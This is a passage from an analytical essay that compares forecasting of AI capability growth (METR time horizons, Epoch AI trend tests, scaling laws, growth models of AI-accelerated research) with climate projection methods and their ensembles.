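| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so the researchers judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. For the ECI, they fitted all eight curves to the scores up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with every later score. They then added the next observation, refitted the curves, and repeated this until the data ran out, a method called expanding-window validation. They measured accuracy by root-mean-square error and had decided in advance to rank the curves on predictions up to six months ahead. A longer horizon would be closer to what forecasters need, but the data cover too few years to test it well.

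They also prepared the data in four ways. The first kept only the models that set a record on release, and the second kept only the main numbered releases from three companies. The other two used a value for every day, and one of these filled the gaps between records with straight lines so that a run of frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

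Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. The best fit across those three used separate trends for reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and AI companies have not focused on training models for these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a break in the trend.

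Agreement between three measures is better evidence than a bend in one, but these three overlap. All mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The test is good evidence that the trend broke, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast the break. By 2026 the researchers knew which feature of the models to split on, whereas a forecaster in early 2024 would hardly have thought to include the curve that won.

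### Why several curves fit and then diverge

Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. For example, if a time horizon doubles every seven months for 18 months and then every four months for the next 18, its path on a logarithmic scale is a line with one bend. A quadratic and a hyperbola can both stay within a quarter of a doubling of that line for all three years. This is a difference of less than 20 per cent in the horizon, much smaller than the usual uncertainty in METR's estimates.

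A six-month test can reject a straight line, but it can hardly choose among the three curves that bend, because six months after the data end their highest forecast is only 1.7 times the lowest. Two years after the data end, the horizon has grown 64-fold on the bent line, about 340-fold on the quadratic and about 19,000-fold on the hyperbola, which goes to infinity two and a half years later. A two-year forecast therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve.

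### Anthropic since October 2025

The break in Epoch AI's test dates from 2024. METR has since looked for a later break at Anthropic and published the results in November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal test results for released and unreleased models, its training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and also interviewed about 15 employees.

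The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and says the earlier period began in March 2024.

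The interval covers random error within one analysis. When METR made other reasonable choices about the data, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the acceleration an artefact. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone may be the better guide. METR's overall judgment was that the rate had doubled on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3.

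The choice of baseline may also inflate the ratio. A period that starts in March 2024 includes months before reasoning models existed, when progress was slower. Part of the 1.9 could therefore reflect the break that Epoch AI had already found.

The public ECI shows no obvious second acceleration. It rose by 20 points in the roughly 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and by somewhat more than 16 in the next 14 months. This comparison of single models is crude, Epoch AI's change of method may have shifted the scale, and the public index omits unreleased models, which matter here. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's public models alone could instead support a single jump at the model called Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. As with the Alaskan temperatures, the difficulty is telling a single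 jump from a faster trend. In his view the internal models rule out the single jump, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Outsiders cannot check the strongest evidence. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the material METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Hydrologists, by contrast, could rerun each other's tests on the same river records. The causes of the current acceleration are also disputed. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 per cent of it, while Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half.

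### When the instrument changes

A weather station can record warming because someone built a car park next to it, even if the regional climate hasn't changed. Measured trends in AI capability can be misleading in the same way, because the tests change and become too easy to measure the best models.

By early 2026, the best models could do most of the tasks in METR's set. METR estimates a model's horizon by comparing the tasks it passes with the harder ones it fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 failed too few for a precise estimate. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Timothy Lee that adding or removing one task could move the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more.

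The METR analysis from March 2026 shows how much the estimates for the strongest models depend on details of the method.

| Change in the analysis | Effect on the time horizon of the strongest models |
|---|---|
| Removing a mistaken penalty term from the fit | Up to 20% lower |
| Using another reasonable curve for success against task length | Up to 35% lower |
| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most others |
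| Capping human task times at 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| Correcting for errors in human task times | Perhaps 30% lower, possibly anywhere from 0 to 60% |

Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower and raises the estimated horizon. When an analyst changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better.

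Nearly all these changes lower the newest estimates more than the old ones, so they also reduce the estimated growth rate. The estimates rose from three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is two doublings in six months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 35 per cent lower and GPT-5's was right, the doubling time was more than four months instead of three.

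Over a longer period the effect is small. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human task times. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might change the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

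The same increase in time horizon may also reflect a larger gain in capability at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's public data with new statistical models and examines how valid the horizon is as a measure of capability. The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, which need not match how difficult they are for AI. If a 40-minute task were hardly more difficult for an AI than a 4-minute one, for example, much of the tenfold gain from GPT-4 to o1 would come from the choice of scale rather than from greater capability.

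*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that calling progress faster or slower requires a scale on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming, and that no measure of AI capability has such a scale. Better tasks would not remove this objection. A time horizon that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 hours accelerates if measured in hours but grows steadily if measured in doublings. A fall in the doubling time is a break in the trend on the second scale, but someone could construct a third scale on which there is no break. This is a good reason not to treat "twice as fast" as a fact about intelligence in general. It matters less to a forecaster who wants to know when models will complete a particular kind of task, since the answer is a date.

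METR extended its task set in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and that some abilities continue to improve exponentially. Much of the extra range depends on METR's estimates of how long a human would take to complete the tasks. In the March analysis, a fifth of these estimates for the old tasks were wrong by more than a factor of four.

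METR also added tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Epoch AI had a similar result with tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard for an employee. These results show a gap in performance but give little evidence of how fast it is changing, because neither group has a long series of results for such tasks.

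### The plateau hypothesis

The opposite reading of the same chart is that growth was about to slow down. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to METR's data:

h = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where h is the time horizon, d is the model's release date and γ is the ceiling. The best fit had its inflection point, where growth in hours per month is fastest, on 6 June 2025. By this account the horizon had already begun to level off, though the paper concluded only that a plateau was plausible.

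At first, a sigmoid looks like an exponential. Its percentage growth rate is δ₁(1 − σ), where δ₁ is the initial rate and σ is the horizon as a fraction of its ceiling. At a tenth of its ceiling, the horizon still grows at 90 per cent of the initial rate, and no test on noisy data would detect the difference. At the inflection point, the horizon is at half its ceiling and the percentage growth rate has halved. Actual horizons in June 2025 were between o1's 40 minutes and GPT-5's three hours. A sigmoid that passed near those values with its inflection in that month would level off below six hours.

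The Opus 4.6 result alone did not quite refute this, because the lower end of its interval was 5.3 hours, but a time horizon of a working week does. It also implied that the doubling time would become much longer after June 2025, but the doubling time became shorter.

A later plateau is still possible. The paper attributed the rapid growth to adding reasoning to ordinary language models, and Epoch AI also found that the break came with reasoning models. If the gain from reasoning is limited, growth will slow once companies have used most of it up, unless another advance arrives first. Fitting a sigmoid cannot show when that will happen, because the data contain almost no information about the ceiling until the curve is well on its way there.

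### A forecast overtaken in weeks

On 14 January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest at that point was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend from 2019 to 2025 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra raised her forecast to 24 hours in case the trend had become steeper, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

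Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. One more doubling in ten months would be enough to reach Cotra's median forecast. By 5 March she thought that forecast was much too conservative. She guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if METR could still measure it.

Most of the error came from the growth rate. From five hours in late November 2025, doubling every seven months gives about 18 hours by the end of 2026, and doubling every four months gives about 48 hours. Cotra had considered a faster trend, but 48 hours is still above her 80th percentile.

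Cotra changed her mind based on evidence beyond a single noisy estimate. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks of more than eight hours in the task set at least once. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. This was the kind of evidence from outside the series that the hydrologists wanted before they would trust a trend.

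Her correction may have gone too far. The working week in the November reports is about 40 hours, which is at the top of her January range and far below her March guess. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

In the full post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also doubts whether hours will remain a useful unit. Nobody can split an hour of debugging between several people, but a project of several months usually breaks down into smaller jobs. If a model can reliably do 80-hour tasks, a team of copies might manage much larger projects, and the measured horizon would rise sharply with little change in the underlying ability. One of her colleagues suggested measuring how long a large team would need to do a task instead.

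Other forecasters revised their dates after METR's report on Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when AI will be able to replace all of a company's human researchers. The forecaster who expected this soonest had given it a 50 per cent chance before 2029. In November, all the forecasters expected it in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development.

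### The cost of a wrong growth rate

A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold in 24 months, while one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. If a forecaster still assumes seven months after the doubling time has fallen to four, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 6 after two years and by a factor of 35 after four. The forecaster would expect 64-fold growth to take 42 months, but it would take 24.

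An error in the level shifts every forecast date by the same amount. If METR's estimate of today's horizon is twice the true value, each date is wrong by one doubling time, or four to seven months. The wide intervals around individual models are therefore less of a problem for long-range forecasts than uncertainty about the slope, which causes errors that grow the further ahead the forecast goes.

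An error in the growth rate distorts long projections most. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* extrapolates a seven-month doubling time to project that capability will grow more than a thousandfold within six years. With a four-month doubling time, the projected growth over the same six years would be about 260,000-fold.

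## What supports a projection beyond past experience

Climate models can project temperatures that nobody has measured because the physics of radiation and heat still applies outside the range of the weather records. AI forecasters also use formulas, but they fitted most of them to the same few years of progress they are trying to project beyond. Their projections have some support from outside that record, though projections of compute have more of it than projections of capability.

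### From doubled carbon dioxide to degrees of warming

Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation that would otherwise carry heat away to space. When its concentration rises, the Earth takes in more energy than it gives off until it has warmed enough to restore the balance. Climate scientists call the initial imbalance the forcing and measure it in watts per square metre:

F ≈ 5.6 × ln(C/C₀)

Here C₀ is the old concentration and C is the new one, so any doubling adds about 3.9 W/m². The formula comes from laboratory measurements of how the gas absorbs radiation and doesn't use any temperature records.

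*Analytical insights into the transient climate response* (2026) gives the standard equation that links forcing to warming:

F(t) − λΔT(t) = N(t)

ΔT is the warming, λ is the extra heat that the planet loses to space for each degree of warming, and N is the remaining imbalance, nearly all of which heats the ocean. Once the ocean has stopped warming, N is zero and ΔT is F/λ. If the only effect of warming were that Earth radiated more heat, λ would be about 3.2 and doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.2°C of warming. But warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and a warmer Earth has less ice to reflect sunlight. With these feedbacks, λ is perhaps 1.3, which gives 3°C for the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, known as the equilibrium climate sensitivity. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assessed it as very likely between 2 and 5°C, and uncertainty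 about clouds accounts for much of that range.

The ocean takes centuries to warm fully, so planners care more about the transient climate response. This is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1 per cent a year, which takes about 70 years. If the ocean is still absorbing 1.5 W/m² by then, the warming is (3.9 − 1.5)/1.3, or about 1.8°C. Forcing depends on the logarithm of the concentration, so it rises in a straight line when the concentration grows by a steady percentage. In simulations of such growth, the temperature also rises in a nearly straight line for 100 to 150 years, which gives planners a physical reason to project the warming as a straight line.

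The same physics helps with the problem Lins and Cohn raised, that a single temperature series gives little evidence of whether its trend is real. *Estimating trends in the global mean temperature record* (2016) replaces the straight line through time with a curve based on the history of forcing. Physics determines the curve's shape, so the temperature data are needed only to estimate a sensitivity and a response time.

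### How past projections turned out

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten matched it within the uncertainties. Some of the others went wrong because they assumed the wrong emissions, so the paper also compared warming per unit of forcing, and 14 of the 17 matched on that test.

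In the middle scenario of James Hansen's 1988 projection, the world warmed about 50 per cent faster than it actually did, mainly because the scenario included too much methane and too many chlorofluorocarbons, which governments were then starting to phase out. But the relation between forcing and warming in Hansen's model was consistent with what happened.

Ten of the 17 succeeded as forecasts, and 14 succeeded as projections, after correcting for the difference between assumed and actual forcings. Modellers had little room to use this correction to excuse a miss, because they had published their assumed forcings in advance and other people measured the actual ones. However, the 17 projections are not independent tests, since they share much of their physics and there is only one Earth to check them against.

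### The limit for grids

Theodore Shepherd argued in *Nature Geoscience* in 2014 that climate projections are stronger for some changes than for others, because global temperature follows from an energy balance but wind patterns have no comparable constraint. Scientists are confident about changes that follow directly from heat and moisture, such as air holding about 7 per cent more water vapour per degree of warming. They are much less confident about changes in atmospheric circulation, which differ between models and also vary a great deal by chance.

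In western Europe, climate models represented the physics of warming correctly but missed part of the warming of the hottest days, the change that matters most for peak demand. Vautard and colleagues (2023), in *Nature Communications*, found that these days had warmed by 3.4°C for each degree of global warming, and that 0.8°C of this came from more frequent southerly winds. None of the 170 simulations they examined, from 32 models, had a contribution from circulation as large as the observed one.

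A planner can rely more on a projected rise in average summer temperature than on a projected change in still, cold weeks. The change in still, cold weeks may matter more for a system that runs mostly on wind.

### What scaling laws predict

The nearest thing that AI forecasters have to a physical law is the scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes at DeepMind and fitted this formula:

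L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The error falls as either grows, but never below 1.69.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also tested its results outside the range of its data. The largest models it fitted had about 16 billion parameters. DeepMind then trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as it had spent on a model four times that size. Chinchilla did better than the larger model, as DeepMind had predicted.

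That is a real success, but the fitted constants have differed between studies. Two years earlier, researchers at OpenAI had concluded that a company with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about 3.2-fold. No accepted theory gives the exponents, so anyone who changes the data or the training method has to fit them again.

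The formula also predicts error rather than usefulness. For Chinchilla it gives an error of 1.94. Multiplying parameters and data by ten each, which takes 100 times the compute, lowers the error to 1.81. At the first error, the model is as unsure about the next token as someone choosing among about seven equally likely options, and at the second, about six. The formula doesn't show whether the larger model could fix a software bug that takes a person four hours. Forecasters need a second relation, between error and performance on tasks, and they can fit it only to past models. Grid planners have a similar gap between global temperature and local wind, but they know the equations of motion for air.

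Since 2024, companies have done a growing share of training after the stage that the formula describes, using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to build reasoning models. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's early 2026 update, argues that reinforcement learning is why time horizons began to grow about tenfold a year instead of threefold, and that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. It would slow because a company can expand reinforcement learning fiftyfold by raising its share of the compute budget from 1 per cent to half, but after that can expand it only about as fast as the budget grows.

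This is a better argument for a slowdown than fitting an S-curve, because it includes a cause and a quantity to watch. But the latest doubling time, 3.6 months, still means tenfold growth a year.

Scaling laws are now mostly an engineering tool inside AI companies. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes a team at Anthropic, led by Ted Moskovitz, that studies scaling to reduce uncertainty before the company commits compute to a training run. Predicting the results of a planned run requires a shorter and safer extrapolation than forecasting what AI will do in 2030.

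### Effective compute and the growth models

Effective compute extends the idea to progress that does not come from more chips. Its weak point is the multiplier for better algorithms, which analysts infer from how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the gain may also come from better data, or from a few techniques that help more as training runs get larger. In that case, compute and algorithms are not separate factors, and slower growth in compute would also slow the gain from algorithms.

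To forecast the multiplier, researchers use growth models borrowed from economics. In the simplest version, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on research labour and on the compute available for experiments:

speed = labour^a × compute^(1−a)

In the Cobb-Douglas form used here, the speed-up in algorithmic progress equals the labour speed-up raised to a power, a. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, sets a at 0.55 and assumes that algorithms supply two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs the rest. If AI makes employees four times as fast at everything they do, algorithmic progress becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast, and overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall rate of progress would require a labour speed-up of 5.3 times.

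Greenblatt acknowledges that the constants are guesses, and other informed people had quite different ones. Greenblatt reports that the AI Futures Project's model needed a speed-up of about 8 for the same doubling. Anthropic wrote that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then seeing, which would be about 40 if the fourfold gain its staff reported is the right baseline.

The form of the equation is a guess as well. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the objection that labour cannot replace experiments beyond some point. In the equation above, enough labour can always make up for a lack of compute. If speed is instead the harmonic mean of labour and compute, four times the labour with the same compute gives 1.6 times the speed, and infinite labour gives twice the speed. The two versions give similar speeds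 for modest increases in labour, but very different speeds when AI does nearly all of the research.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, also publishes its own growth model. Its paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates how much faster software progress would be once AI could do all the research. The estimate draws on surveys, a list of things such systems could do and a Cobb-Douglas model. It ranges from 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. The highest value is 16 times the lowest, compared with 2.5 times for climate sensitivity.

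### Cotra's calculation

In November 2026 Cotra used this kind of model to work out what METR's report on Anthropic implied. She started from an uncertain measurement, METR's estimate that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before.

The next step assumes that the company's training compute kept growing at its old rate, so that better algorithms caused all of the acceleration. If algorithms used to supply a share s of progress and now advance x times as fast, then

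sx + (1 − s) = 2, so x = 1 + 1/s

A share of two-thirds gives 2.5, and one half gives 3. Cotra got the same range, "based on reasonable assumptions", and widened it to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused the whole acceleration. Nobody has measured s well.

She then assumed that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so a is 0.5. Under that assumption, the rate of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. This step depends entirely on the assumed exponent and on experiment compute having followed its earlier trend.

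Finally, ideas get harder to find. In the past, hiring and growth in compute roughly made up for this. When the pace of progress doubles, researchers use up the easier ideas twice as fast, but the human workforce grows no faster, so AI has to contribute more each month just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guessed that after several months of this the labour speed-up would be perhaps 10, but called the figure very uncertain.

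The table shows how much the result depends on *a*. Greenblatt considered values of 0.3 and 0.7 for *a* somewhat plausible. The figures don't include the last adjustment, for harder ideas.

| Weight on labour (a) | Labour needed if algorithms advance 2× as fast | 2.5× as fast | 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7× | 3.7× | 4.8× |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5× | 5.3× | 7.4× |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4× | 6.3× | 9× |
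| 0.3 | 10× | 21× | 39× |

Cotra was surprised by how closely her figure of 10 matched the speed-up of about 12 that Anthropic's staff informally reported. The match is weak support, because putting 12 into Greenblatt's version makes overall progress nearly three times as fast, which is at the upper end of what METR thought possible. Measures of activity are no better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

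Even a small controlled experiment is more informative. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of working time to make the same model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the comparison was with an older model rather than unaided work, the total speed-up from AI on this task could be much larger. But the experiment covered only one task, with a number to optimise, and research also involves deciding what is worth trying.

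Tadepalli objects to the assumption about experiment compute. A company whose researchers become faster has good reason to give them more compute, since otherwise they would have to wait to test their ideas. In Greenblatt's version, making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast requires a labour speed-up of 5.3 if experiment compute stays on its old path, but only 2.5 if compute also rises to 2.5 times that path. According to You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure rose from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to almost $10 billion in just three months, July to September 2026. These figures do not settle whether experiment compute is rising above its old path, because a continuation of fourfold growth would leave compute on that path, and total spending does not show how much went to experiments.

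### One test of a growth model

Growth models of AI research have nothing comparable to the 17 climate projections, but one of them has faced a clear test. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published forecasts from their AI Futures Model. Even the most aggressive version gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. METR's report implied a factor of about 1.7. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

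The forecasters then kept only the model runs that reached 1.7 in November. In these runs, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. They looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

Nearly all of the runs missed, and discarding those that did does not fix the cause, so the new dates deserve less trust than their precision suggests. METR's estimate may also have been too high, in which case the model was less wrong than it looks. Hausfather and colleagues could separate errors in the physics from errors in the emission assumptions because the actual forcings were public. Doing the same for the AI Futures Model would require knowing how much labour and experiment compute the companies used.

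### Feedback

The AI capabilities that forecasters are trying to predict help to produce later capabilities, whereas a utility that builds for a heatwave does not make the heatwave more likely.

Suppose that capability doubles every six months, but AI's help with research makes each doubling 20 per cent shorter than the one before. Five doublings then take about 20 months instead of 30. The formula also implies infinitely many doublings within 30 months, so something outside it must intervene before then. Now suppose that each doubling also requires 25 per cent more research than the last. The two effects cancel (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and capability keeps doubling every six months. A steady trend may therefore result from two strong effects cancelling out, and a forecaster who has only the trend cannot see that a small change in either would end it.

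Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips and helps to build more chips. It gives about a 50 per cent chance that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress if nobody acts to slow it. Software is the loop to watch first, because a new algorithm can be in use within weeks, while a chip factory takes years to build.

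In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes another feedback loop, in which more revenue pays for more compute, which produces better models that earn more revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025.

Forecasts also affect investment, as they did in the semiconductor industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the period to two years, and the trend became known as Moore's law. From the early 1990s, the industry published roadmaps that set out what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve, and by when, for the trend to continue. Makers of lenses, chemicals and machines planned their research around those dates, because a supplier who was late would miss a generation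 of chips. Moore's law held for decades partly because thousands of engineers worked to a schedule based on it. The last international roadmap in that form came out in 2016, after progress had become slower and more expensive.

Investors who believe a compute trend will continue can keep it going, but only for as long as they believe in it. A forecast can also lead people to act in ways that stop it from coming true. Lifland and colleagues' dates assume no deliberate slowdown, but they call for a pause in the same article. If companies paused, nobody could tell whether the forecast would have been right.

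### Conditioning on compute and investment

Climate projections also depend on human choices, so climate scientists make each projection conditional on a path of emissions. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) uses a measure that does this directly, the warming per unit of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. The IPCC's best estimate is about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, so another 25 years at 40 billion tonnes a year would add about 0.45°C.

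In the RAND Corporation report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend something similar for AI. They want forecasters to ask how a timeline changes under different investment or diplomatic scenarios, and compute-based models to be subjected to the same kind of adversarial scrutiny as climate models.

This can work for compute, because chips and data centres take a long time to build and outsiders can estimate their number. Compute growth also has limits that do not come from the trend line. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that the top companies' compute has been growing faster than the world's total supply because they have been taking a larger share of it. If a company started with a tenth of all AI compute and grew its compute fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would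 need the world's entire supply within five years. Money looks like a less immediate limit, at least according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which used Anthropic as its test case.

Conditioning helps much less with the step from compute to capability. It works for the climate because the relation between emissions and warming stays nearly the same whichever path people choose, and because warming has little effect on emissions over a few decades. Neither condition holds for AI. Two companies with the same compute can progress at different speeds if one has better AI systems doing its research, and the quality of those systems depends on earlier progress. A forecaster can remove the money loop by assuming a path for investment, but the software loop remains in the projection. In the table above, the labour needed to double progress still ranged from under 3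 to nearly 40 with compute held to its old path.

In this respect, AI growth models are closer to energy planners' models of investment and technology than to climate models. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues write in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) that reality has diverged a long way from those models' projections. Solar power and batteries repeatedly did better than expected, while pathways that prominently featured hydrogen and carbon capture left out many of the obstacles to building them. The models contain plenty of correct engineering, but the outcomes depended on costs, politics and behaviour, which follow no conservation law.

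Elder and colleagues conclude that modellers should use such models to find mechanisms that others can test, and should stop offering the projections as the result. Cotra's calculation is useful in this way even if 10 is the wrong number, because it shows that the weight on labour matters more than the exact size of the acceleration. Researchers could estimate that weight if they knew how experiment compute and AI labour had changed over the same months. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing how much research AI performs and how the company allocates its compute. With a few years of such figures from several companies, researchers could test growth models much as Hausfather and colleagues tested climate models.

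## Model ensembles and what their spread means

Climate scientists rarely rely on a single model run and instead interpret the results of an ensemble, a set of runs that differ in model, starting state or assumptions. The spread of a climate ensemble is probably narrower than the range of what could happen, because the models share some of their mistakes. AI forecasts probably share more of their mistakes than climate models do.

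### Kinds of ensemble

A multi-model ensemble combines models from different research centres. The best known comes from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which centres run their models under the same emission scenarios and publish the output in a common format. *Developing Guidelines for Working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Perez-Carrasquilla and colleagues) counts more than 84 models from at least 43 institutes.

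In a perturbed-parameter ensemble, researchers vary settings in one model that nobody can measure precisely, such as those that control how clouds form. In an initial-condition ensemble, they run one unchanged model many times from slightly different starting states. The atmosphere is chaotic, so the simulated weather soon differs from run to run. The average over many runs shows how the model responds to greenhouse gases.

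An initial-condition ensemble can't reveal the errors of its own model, which is why having 200 simulated years from a single model was a limitation for France's grid operator. Very small ensembles can also give the wrong answer. Katzenberger and colleagues cite a study in which sets of two or three simulations showed warming after a volcanic eruption, although eruptions are known to cool the climate. They suggest using at least five models, since errors fall quickly up to about that number and slowly after it.

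### Weather, models and emissions

Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, worked out how much of the uncertainty in temperature projections comes from natural variability, how much from differences between models, and how much from not knowing future emissions. They used 15 models, each run under three emission scenarios. They fitted a smooth curve to each run and treated the wiggles around it as natural variability (I). The variance between the models' curves under the same scenario gave the model uncertainty (M), and the variance between the scenarios' averages gave the scenario uncertainty (S). The total is then

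T = M + I + S

For the first decade ahead, natural variability made up 40 to 60 per cent of the total uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, differences between models were the largest part almost everywhere. By the ninth, the emission scenario mattered most over much of the globe, although model differences still dominated at high latitudes. For rainfall, natural variability matters for longer. Hawkins and Sutton (2011), in *The potential to narrow uncertainty in projections of regional precipitation change*, found that it was the main source of uncertainty everywhere in the first decade, and in many regions until the third.

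The choice of emission scenario makes little difference to temperatures over roughly the next thirty years, so a grid planner working on the next decade needs many simulated weather years more than several scenarios. For a power line that will stand for eighty years, the planner needs the scenarios as well.

The method's weak point is the smooth curve, because a slow natural swing can look like part of the trend. Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, replaced the curves with averages over seven initial-condition ensembles of 16 to 100 runs each. The original method worked well for the whole globe, with a possible error of less than 20 per cent, but the error could reach 50 per cent for smaller areas such as the British Isles.

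### Why the spread is not a probability

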